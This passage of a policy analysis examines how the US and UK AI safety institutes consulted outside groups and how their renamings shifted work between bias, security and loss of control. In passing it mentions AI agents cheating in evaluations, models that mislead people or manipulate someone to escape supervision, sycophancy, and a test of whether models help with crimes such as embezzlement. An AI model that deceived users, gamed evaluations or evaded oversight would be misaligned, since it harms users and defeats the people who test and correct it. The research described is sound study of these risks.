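Membership shows that NIST gave an organisation some chance to be heard, but evidence of influence would be a decision that came out differently because of what the organisation said. The consortium's private meetings offer no such evidence, but the US institute also published two drafts of its guidance on the misuse of AI models (NIST AI 800-1) and invited comments on both from anyone, including those outside the consortium.

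The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets seven voluntary objectives for developers. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Developers should anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, make sure it is under control before release, respond to incidents afterwards and tell the public what they are doing.

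The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept this structure in the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) but changed much of the advice.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat | Match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider the organisation's tolerance for risk |
| Release | Release only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | If the risk cannot be managed, consider changing or delaying the release |
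| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Sharing information on risk management | Choose independent recipients who could disclose failings publicly | Share with other developers, deployers and suppliers, as appropriate |
| Complaints | Deal with concerns from employees and contractors | Deal with concerns from the public as well |
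| Bias and discrimination | Named as outside the scope | No longer named, but still not covered |

The institute also added long appendices on testing methods, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. It gave more advice to other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores. It put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or an older model. This is a sensible comparison, though it can make each new model look harmless if similar ones are already available.

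Most of the changes in the table gave developers more freedom. The exception is the advice on complaints, which gave outsiders a way to report misuse. Both drafts included advice that companies publish regular transparency reports, and both allowed for halting a model's development if the developer could not protect it from theft.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says the institute received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The document does not show which comments led to which changes, so readers have to work this out by comparing what groups asked for with what they got.

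Industry has the strongest claim to have changed the text. The SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked the institute to recognise how poorly anyone can measure misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In the second draft, the institute added a footnote accepting that some objectives "may be difficult to fully achieve" with current science. It did not adopt the association's label, and it changed its own term for every objective from "aspirational outcome" in the first draft to "target outcome" in the second. The association also complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike, and the second allowed developers of different sizes to apply the advice differently.

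The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024. It later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Lobbying groups have an incentive to report success to their members, but NIST's summary of the changes includes better guidance for developers of open models.

The catastrophic-risk coalition also had some success. The Center for AI Policy was not on the consortium's launch list, but it commented in both rounds. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on what developers should do at each stage of a model's life. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The institute's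 original advice to set risk thresholds had drawn on that centre's research, citing *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) by Leonie Koessler and colleagues. The institute dropped that advice from the second draft, so safety researchers lost ground on this question during the consultation.

There is no comparable evidence for the present-harm coalition. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights and liberties, commented on the second draft (CDT, 2025), too late to affect that draft. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, nearly two months after the Trump administration took office.

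This coalition also had less to gain from commenting because of what the guidance covered. Both drafts addressed sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, which are serious present harms. For discrimination, the institute referred readers to other documents, including the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. An article in Tech Policy Press describes this as a wider pattern in which governments study the harms they see as threats to the nation and neglect those affecting workers, women and minorities. The institute had chosen which harms to cover before it asked for comments, and that was the decision these groups would most have wanted to change.

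### Britain's less formal approach

The UK institute has never had an equivalent of the consortium. Its contact with outside groups began with the invitations to Bletchley Park, which were less one-sided than the October 2023 open letter of protest suggests. The government's list of attendees included the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which had signed the letter, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belong to the catastrophic-risk coalition. No trade union was on the list. Campaigners could make their case at the summit, but the session that produced its statement on model testing was for governments and companies.

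No civil-society organisation is known to have held a standing seat at the institute since then. The closest case is the head of Redwood Research, who sits on the board of a single research fund, the Alignment Project. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which gave them a real opportunity to correct the evidence but no say in what the institute tests.

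Outside groups can also influence an institute through research grants. A university or charity that wins one can spend months on a problem and may change what the institute knows about it. But the institute sets the questions, so a group that wants to challenge its priorities has no reason to expect a grant for doing so.

Informal meetings are harder to assess because few are publicly documented. The best-documented ones, such as the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, involve companies, and nothing similar is on record for unions or civil-rights groups. Britain's informality may have helped it act faster, since officials could ring the person they needed without convening nearly 300 organisations, but it also let them choose whom to consult.

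Parliamentary committees are more open. They publish the evidence they receive, and a union or charity can submit evidence without an invitation. They can also question ministers about the institute, as the Commons science committee did in 2024 over access to models, but they cannot make the government follow their advice.

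## What the UK institute's new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but his department said the same day that the institute would not focus on bias. Groups concerned with present harms saw this as a retreat. How far they were right depends on what the government had promised them in 2023 and how much of that the institute had done.

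### The remit before 2025

Six days before the Bletchley summit opened, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that a new institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used almost the same words.

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four areas for early testing: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. Some of these tests would follow a model's release and use incident reports and usage data. Officials also suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data and help set up a way for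 the public to report harms.

The same paper defined "AI safety" as preventing harms of many kinds, including social and economic ones, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Kyle used "security" differently in the institute's name, to mean protecting the country from hostile states, terrorists and criminals who use AI.

By February 2025 the institute had published little on societal impacts. Of the 25 posts on its blog since the previous February, only two were mainly about effects on users or society. One invited grant applications, and the other reported a survey on whether AI should behave like a person. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, more than a thousand people took part, and most British respondents thought that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. No post's title or one-line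 summary mentioned bias or discrimination, although the full posts could have discussed them in passing.

Officials knew about the imbalance by May 2024, when the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* said that the institute had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm. It added that the danger to people also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model, a point close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection to testing models in isolation.

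The proposed remedy was a grant programme for "systemic" safety, which the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced at a summit in Seoul that month. Applications opened in October with the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, which called for research on what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks adopt advanced models, as well as on misinformation and changes in the labour market. It also encouraged academics to work with industry and civil society. Kyle changed the name four months later, before the institute had announced any awards.

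### What Kyle announced

Kyle presented the change at the Munich Security Conference. In the accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". A few paragraphs earlier, his department had written that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

He and his officials then described the limit in several ways. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the institute would not focus on bias. But in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said only that its work "doesn't centre on"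 such questions. He added that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

The softest version would allow an occasional test of bias, while the press release suggests there would be none. The version in the speech leaves open whether the institute would test for bias. Scientists can measure whether a model gives women worse career advice than men without deciding what counts as discrimination, because Parliament has already defined it in the Equality Act. Kyle also paired bias with freedom of speech, although the founding paper had made only bias a priority for testing.

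His claim about the institute's priorities fairly described most of what it had published but was wrong about its remit, because Sunak's government had made societal impacts one of the four areas for testing.

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the whole economy adopt AI safely. He did not suggest that either would test frontier models for discrimination before release. Andy Burnham abolished the department 17 months later.

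In the speech, Kyle said that the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". The press release left this subject out, so it was understandable that some people thought he had dropped it as well. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok".

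Meyer also thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing fits this explanation, and so does Kyle's remark that testing was "not a barrier to market access". But Kyle's stated reason was that the public would expect such an institute to work on security, and he did not mention American pressure in anything he published at the time.

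### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced a memorandum of understanding between the British government and Anthropic. A new Sovereign AI unit, separate from the institute, had negotiated it. The two sides would share ideas about using AI in public services and scientific research. Meyer reported that the government also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to show how people use AI at work. The agreement was not exclusive, and neither side mentioned money.

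The memorandum gave the institute no new access to models, but it complicated the government's position, because ministers wanted Anthropic's help with public services while their own scientists were looking for faults in its products. Ministers also said they would seek similar agreements with other leading companies. Nobody has shown that these arrangements affected any test, and the institute later published unfavourable findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, announcing the partnership alongside the institute's new name made it harder to present the two as unconnected.

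### How the coalitions responded

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the press release that the company would continue to work closely with the institute. He had no obvious reason to object, since the institute's remit still included the tests most useful to Anthropic. When the institute published its research agenda in May, the trade association techUK gave its members a neutral account, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), which described the mission as "refined" to concentrate on the most serious risks.

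The present-harm coalition was more critical. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address them. Kyle gave a partial answer in his letter to Onwurah, but only after the criticism.

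Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly worried about the data companies use to train models. He said that if the government stopped taking an interest, the largest internet platforms would make choices about that data out of public view.

The AI Now Institute, which had signed the protest letter before Bletchley, responded differently. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the use of frontier models in defence. She wrote that these models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. But she warned that superficial checks could give such systems a "clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted independent evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.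 She therefore objected to how the UK institute might do security work, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence would not address that objection.

Catastrophic-risk groups seem to have said little in public about the change. Kyle kept loss of control in the remit and cited Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which warned about it, so these groups had less to protest about.

### Publications before and after

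The institute's blog is a rough way to check whether its research changed. The table covers all 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026 and counts each one once, by the main subject of its title and one-line summary. Posts with several subjects, or no clear one, are in the last row before the total.

| Main subject | Before the change (12 months) | First year after | February to October 2026 |
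|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and safeguards against it, including cyberattacks, biology and crime | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Loss of control and misbehaving models | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Effects on users and society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Testing methods, tests on several subjects, partnerships and other news | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 39 |

The number of posts about users and society did not fall. They made up 8% of the total before the change, 15% in the following year and 8% in the most recent period. Posts on misuse and loss of control rose from three before the change to 24 in the most recent period.

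The table exaggerates this growth because it puts the early pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the general row. Those tests covered several subjects but dealt largely with misuse. Another reader might categorise a few posts differently. The count gives a short partnership notice the same weight as a major study, and it omits research that never appeared on the blog.

The timing does not prove that the new name caused the shift. Models became much better at cyberattacks in 2026, which would have been a good reason to study the subject more even under the old name. The institute also had more technical staff by then. Its posts on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) show that it was already planning work on loss of control in August 2024.

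None of the 72 later posts mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary, and neither did any of the 25 earlier ones. This absence is easier to connect with Kyle's decision, because the founding paper had given the institute a reason to take up these subjects as it grew, and Kyle removed that reason.

### Research on persuasion, sycophancy and everyday use

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute set out six areas of risk. Four were close to the new name's focus on security: cyber misuse, dual-use science, crime and autonomous systems. The other two were human influence and societal resilience, and the institute described its work on societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. So three months after Kyle narrowed the remit, the institute was adding research on some of the social effects in the founding paper.

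| Societal impact named in 2023 | Examples of later work |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Experiments published in *Science* in December 2025 |
| Psychological effects | Plans to study emotional bonds with chatbots; work on sycophancy in April 2026 |
| Democracy and trust | A study in September 2025 of how voters use chatbots for political information |
| Privacy | Two research grants announced in April 2025 |
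| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | No blog post or grant with either as its stated subject |

The human influence team mostly runs studies with volunteers. In one study, a "detective" chats with another player to work out that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. Both people and chatbots play each role, so researchers can measure how well a model reads intentions and misleads a person, and whether some groups of people are easier to deceive than others.

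The institute justified this game partly by its relevance to loss of control, since a system might have to manipulate someone to escape supervision. The results could also help protect customers from deceptive sales chatbots. Persuasion research can be useful to both a security agency and a consumer group, which may explain why it survived the change of remit.

The team's work continued in June 2026, when AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech. Most British respondents to the institute's earlier survey had wanted such disclosure.

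In April 2026 AISI published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *Ask Don't Tell* found that the way a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic the answer is. Sycophancy matters to ordinary users because someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a failing relationship may get agreement when they need advice. The institute had planned in its 2025 agenda to test whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off.

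These studies concern people who choose to talk to a chatbot, while the 2023 letter was mostly about people who had no choice, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. The institute's work on societal resilience is closer to their situation. The institute said it would concentrate on sectors where people meet AI in ways they cannot necessarily "control or consent to", and would use interviews, case studies and field observations as well as data.

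This broader effort could have answered many of the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms. But the UK institute's list of large-scale risks covered overreliance on AI, unstable markets, unreliable outputs that endanger health, job disruption, infrastructure failures and mass-produced content, and did not include discrimination. The UK institute's analysis of AI agent tools and its pilot study on workplace productivity, both from early 2026, are part of this effort.

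### Where the grant money went

| Programme | Applications opened | Money | Awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | October 2024 | £4 million for the first phase | 20, from over 300 applications | AI in workplaces, public services and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Not listed | Open questions in AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse |
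| Alignment Project | Summer 2025 | £27 million, including outside donations | 60, from over 800 applications | Making AI systems follow human intentions |

The systemic safety grants began under the old name, and the institute announced the winners seven weeks after the change. More than 150 outside reviewers produced a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed. The institute made the final selection and did not use it to reject the projects furthest from national security.

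The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects. By title and summary, seven deal with workers or local government, misinformation, or privacy. Another five concern the use of AI in finance, healthcare, the courts, transport and hazardous industries. The remaining eight are mostly about how AI agents behave and how to secure the systems they run on. None of the 20 has discrimination in its title. One project planned to develop training in AI risks for union workers, a rare link between the institute and organised labour.

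Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported in 2024 that the government had set aside £8.5 million for the programme and expected to release more money in later phases. The institute had not announced a second round on its blog by late October 2026.

The newer programmes moved closer to the institute's core subjects. On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute invited applicants to the Challenge Fund to work on questions such as how attackers manipulate AI systems or get past their safeguards. It also welcomed proposals on other aspects of safe and secure AI, so social research was not excluded, but the page did little to encourage it.

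In July 2025, five months after dropping "Safety" from its name, the institute launched what became a much larger programme, the Alignment Project, on one of the safety movement's central concerns. It started with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy also funded Transformer.)

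By February 2026, total funding for alignment research through the AI Security Institute had reached £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to develop an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT received another grant to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Bengio also advises the institute, an overlap that illustrates how small this research community is. Outside experts reviewed the proposals.

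The Alignment Project's £27 million was nearly seven times the first phase of the systemic safety grants. About 7% of applicants succeeded in each programme, so a lack of interest in the smaller one does not explain the difference. Some of the extra money came from outside donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Nobody with comparable wealth offered to add money for research on workplace discrimination, as companies and safety philanthropies did for alignment.

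These donations tie the institute more closely to companies whose models it tests. The money goes to outside researchers, not to the people who test the models, and alignment research can benefit everyone if it works. But an institute that hopes for another contribution has one more reason to stay on good terms with the donor. Khlaaf wanted to keep this sort of industry partnership separate from evaluation.

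Growth in this area was not guaranteed either. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, it was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow.

### The police and defence partners

Kyle named four partners for the institute in February 2025. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, would work with a new criminal-misuse team. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess models' scientific abilities. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre.

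Only some of this was new. The founding paper had already said that the institute would draw on the defence and national-security community, and Kyle's letter to Onwurah described the defence laboratory as an existing partner. The criminal-misuse team was the clearest addition, which gave the institute a regular partner whose main interest was crimes against the public.

The institute and other government bodies wrote a set of requests for technical assistance to test whether models would help criminals. One was for a way to embezzle money from a company without alerting its internal controls. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded and repeated the requests to build a larger set, which they gave to several models. They used another model to grade each response as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The early version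 tested only single questions in text, so it could not measure what a persistent criminal might obtain over a long conversation. In 2026 the institute added a method for measuring how models could assist in three more complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

The team also works on the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle said that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. The renamed institute therefore studies present harms as well as future dangers, but the present harms it studies are also crimes or threats to security. Discrimination is usually a matter for civil law and regulators, and it may come from a government department or a respectable employer, which the Home Office would not ordinarily treat as a criminal threat.

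Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. He said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. This gave security partners access to findings that campaign groups could not see. The institute has since published several studies of Chinese models, so some of its findings are now public.

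By October 2026 the security partnerships had extended to emergency planning. The Cabinet Office said that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how Britain should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers were also considering whether to strengthen the cyber-security bill then before Parliament to cover systems that escape human oversight. Loss of control had become part of the government's routine security work, which would have been hard to predict from the press release of February 2025.

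### Standing with each coalition since then

The new name did not damage the institute's relations with developers, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed further research agreements with it. A more serious problem arose in September 2026 when, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute's closer attention to national security had not protected it from US security policy. Access resumed after 17 days.

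Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could still be an "honest broker" in technical research because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. They mean a broker between countries and technical communities, not between developers and their critics. They want it to help British testing firms win business, which they acknowledge would go beyond its current remit and need a political decision. They also advise it not to become a research funder, although the Alignment Project had been one of its best links with safety researchers.

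Those researchers had good reason to accept the institute under either name. It paid for their work, published more about loss of control and attracted donations from philanthropies that share their concerns, including Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Campaigners for binding rules gained less, because the change gave the institute no power over releases. In October, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

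The present-harm coalition lost the most from the change, even though the institute cancelled no prominent programme on bias. Before February 2025, a civil-rights group could ask officials why they had not yet run the discrimination tests promised in the founding paper. Now it has to persuade ministers to put the subject back into the institute's remit before it can ask for those tests.

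## What the US institute's new names changed

The US AI Safety Institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025 and "AI" in autumn 2026. The biggest changes to its work came between the two renamings, in summer 2026, when the White House put security agencies in charge of the most sensitive tests of American models and reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its reviews. Officials would probably have done the same whatever the institute was called, because they were reacting to models that had become very good at hacking.

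### What the institute was for in 2024

The institute had a broad job when the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023. It was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study new risks and deal with known ones. Its strategy, published in May 2024, set the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the organisations that work on the subject.

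The work on AI-generated content, also called synthetic content, had the most obvious appeal to the present-harm coalition. In November 2024 NIST published guidance on recording where a file came from, hiding watermarks in it and detecting fakes. It also covered sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Little of this required access to an unreleased model, so the institute could work on it with groups without models of their own.

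The institute's remit also included national security. In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI made it the government's primary contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The institute would lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, would develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

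A month later the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members, including the NSA, came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and equipment, develop tests and carry out joint assessments in areas from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. TRAINS continued after the first renaming and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

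The Biden administration began the turn to national security, alongside the institute's other work, about seven months before the June 2025 name change.

### Lutnick's statement

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would be reorganised as CAISI. Congress had never written the institute into law, so he could rename it and change its tasks by press release. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks, and NIST still publishes nearly the same list under the centre's third name.

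| Subject | 2024 | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Primary government contact for voluntary testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Same |
| Unclassified tests | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, system autonomy and others | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same |
| Synthetic content | Guidance on labelling and detection | Not listed | Not listed |
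| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American models; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other governments | Cooperation on safety testing | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Same |

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". In a narrow sense, the word covers dangers that a tester can show today, such as a model breaking into a practice network, but not dangers that depend on a forecast, such as a future system escaping human control. The examples no longer include "system autonomy", which supports this narrow reading. That reading would worry the catastrophic-risk coalition. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and the centre did not abandon the subject. Its research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a form of misbehaviour that safety researchers study closely.

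Lutnick limited the institute's evaluations to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", which leaves out discrimination even though testers can measure it.

The new centre inherited most of its role as industry's main contact from Biden's memorandum, though critics could easily take that role as a sign of capture. Lutnick added to it by describing the centre's purpose as "harnessing" commercial AI as well as securing it, and he named no contact for unions, consumers or civil-rights groups. The old institute at least had a consortium in which such groups could take part.

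The task of guarding against foreign regulation was new and harder to combine with brokerage, because developers and their critics disagree about regulation, for example over the European Union's AI Act. A laboratory can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack without taking a view on what the law should be. Once it is also responsible for opposing certain laws abroad, foreign officials and campaigners have a reason to ask whether its findings serve that purpose. In Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's terms, Lutnick had moved the centre towards the advocate's end of the continuum.

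He also said that national security had long been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute could not regulate anyone and its published guidance was voluntary, so this was an odd complaint. It makes more sense as a message that the new administration would not turn such guidance into rules.

The change of administration best explains all these revisions. NIST had removed fairness and synthetic content from the consortium's agreement in March, while the institute still had its old name. Officials had therefore begun to carry out the policy before they announced it with the renaming.

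### Three reactions to the first renaming

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, was relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its president, Brad Carson, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited this continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public. He thought the remaining problem was getting the centre enough money and authority.

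Carvao (2025), in an opinion article featured by Harvard Kennedy School, thought that the name change from AISI to CAISI mattered, though it added only one letter to the acronym. He saw a turn from a vision of AI governance that stressed "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

For the next year, events mostly supported Carson. The centre tested dozens of models, reached agreements with more developers and helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their products. The catastrophic-risk coalition also thought the new centre was worth building on. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes addressing extreme risks through a larger "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department, with its own high-security computers. Carvao's concern about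 public accountability looked better founded in June 2026, when the centre's reviews stopped appearing, although the reasons had little to do with the name.

American civil-rights and labour groups seem to have said little about Lutnick's announcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact had protested as soon as the British government said its institute would not focus on bias. American officials made no such statement in June, and the American groups had less to lose because the consortium's agreement already no longer included fairness.

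### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which gave the centre more detailed instructions. The centre was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, to look for backdoors in foreign systems used in critical infrastructure, and to help federal agencies recruit AI researchers and share information about testing.

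The administration also wanted the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre did this in its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi. Such tests are worthwhile because people who use a chatbot to learn about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square may not know that its developer had to satisfy Chinese censors. But the plan asked the centre to study and report on political bias only in Chinese models. It dealt with ideological bias in American models through the government's purchasing rules.

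In the plan, officials also told NIST as a whole to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. This probably mattered more to the present-harm coalition than the centre's name, because companies use the guide when deciding which risks to check for in ordinary products.

Despite its subtitle, "Winning the Race", the document supported work that safety researchers wanted. It called for the centre to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers) and on methods for controlling AI systems. The catastrophic-risk coalition was already interested in both areas, which were now justified by the military's need for reliable systems.

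All of this followed from the administration's policy. The administration could have given the same orders to an institute with the old name, and some of the institute's existing work would have met them.

The centre also worked on subjects other than weapons and China. NIST's list of publications and agreements from late 2025 and early 2026 includes a paper on the statistics of model testing, a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under another agreement, with the General Services Administration, the centre would help evaluate AI before federal agencies bought it. These evaluations could address the present-harm coalition's concerns, because agencies use what they buy to make decisions about the public. However, NIST's short description does not indicate that the evaluations would cover discrimination.

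### The hacking alarm and Executive Order 14409

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 alarmed officials in spring 2026. According to the think tank IFP, the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

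The administration's attitude to testing changed quickly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements the centre signed with developers in May as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. The centre then seemed likely to benefit from the alarm.

A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave most of the new authority to other agencies. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order with comments from the think tank's researchers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier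 model".

The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners would get the model early so that they could fix their systems before attackers had the same tool. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Developers decide whether to take part, and Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence.

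The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that the centre did not at least share the lead, given its experience. The NSA, which in 2024 joined a taskforce that the institute chaired, would now make the main decision after consulting others.

Remler's colleagues found other gaps. James Sanders pointed out that the order covered only cyber risks, although biological misuse was also a concern. The order also applied only to models a company planned to release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without showing it to anyone. Vivek Chilukuri thought that a voluntary system could work for a while but that it left national security to "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies".

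The companies had some influence on the order. Michelle Nie of CNAS notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, which some industry officials considered too long. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw that draft at the last moment, after leading developers had reviewed it. The final order allowed 30 days. Developers could evidently take their objections straight to the White House, so they did not need the centre as an intermediary on the issue that mattered most to them.

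Alarm over hacking explains why Trump issued an order even though his administration had recently opposed new oversight. The order's voluntary form reflects the administration's general dislike of regulation. The order gave classified cyber tests to the NSA, as Biden's memorandum had done in 2024. Lutnick had kept that division by assigning the centre "unclassified" evaluations, but the order went further by making the classified tests decisive. It is hard to trace any of this to the 2025 name change.

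### The halt in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share its findings within government.

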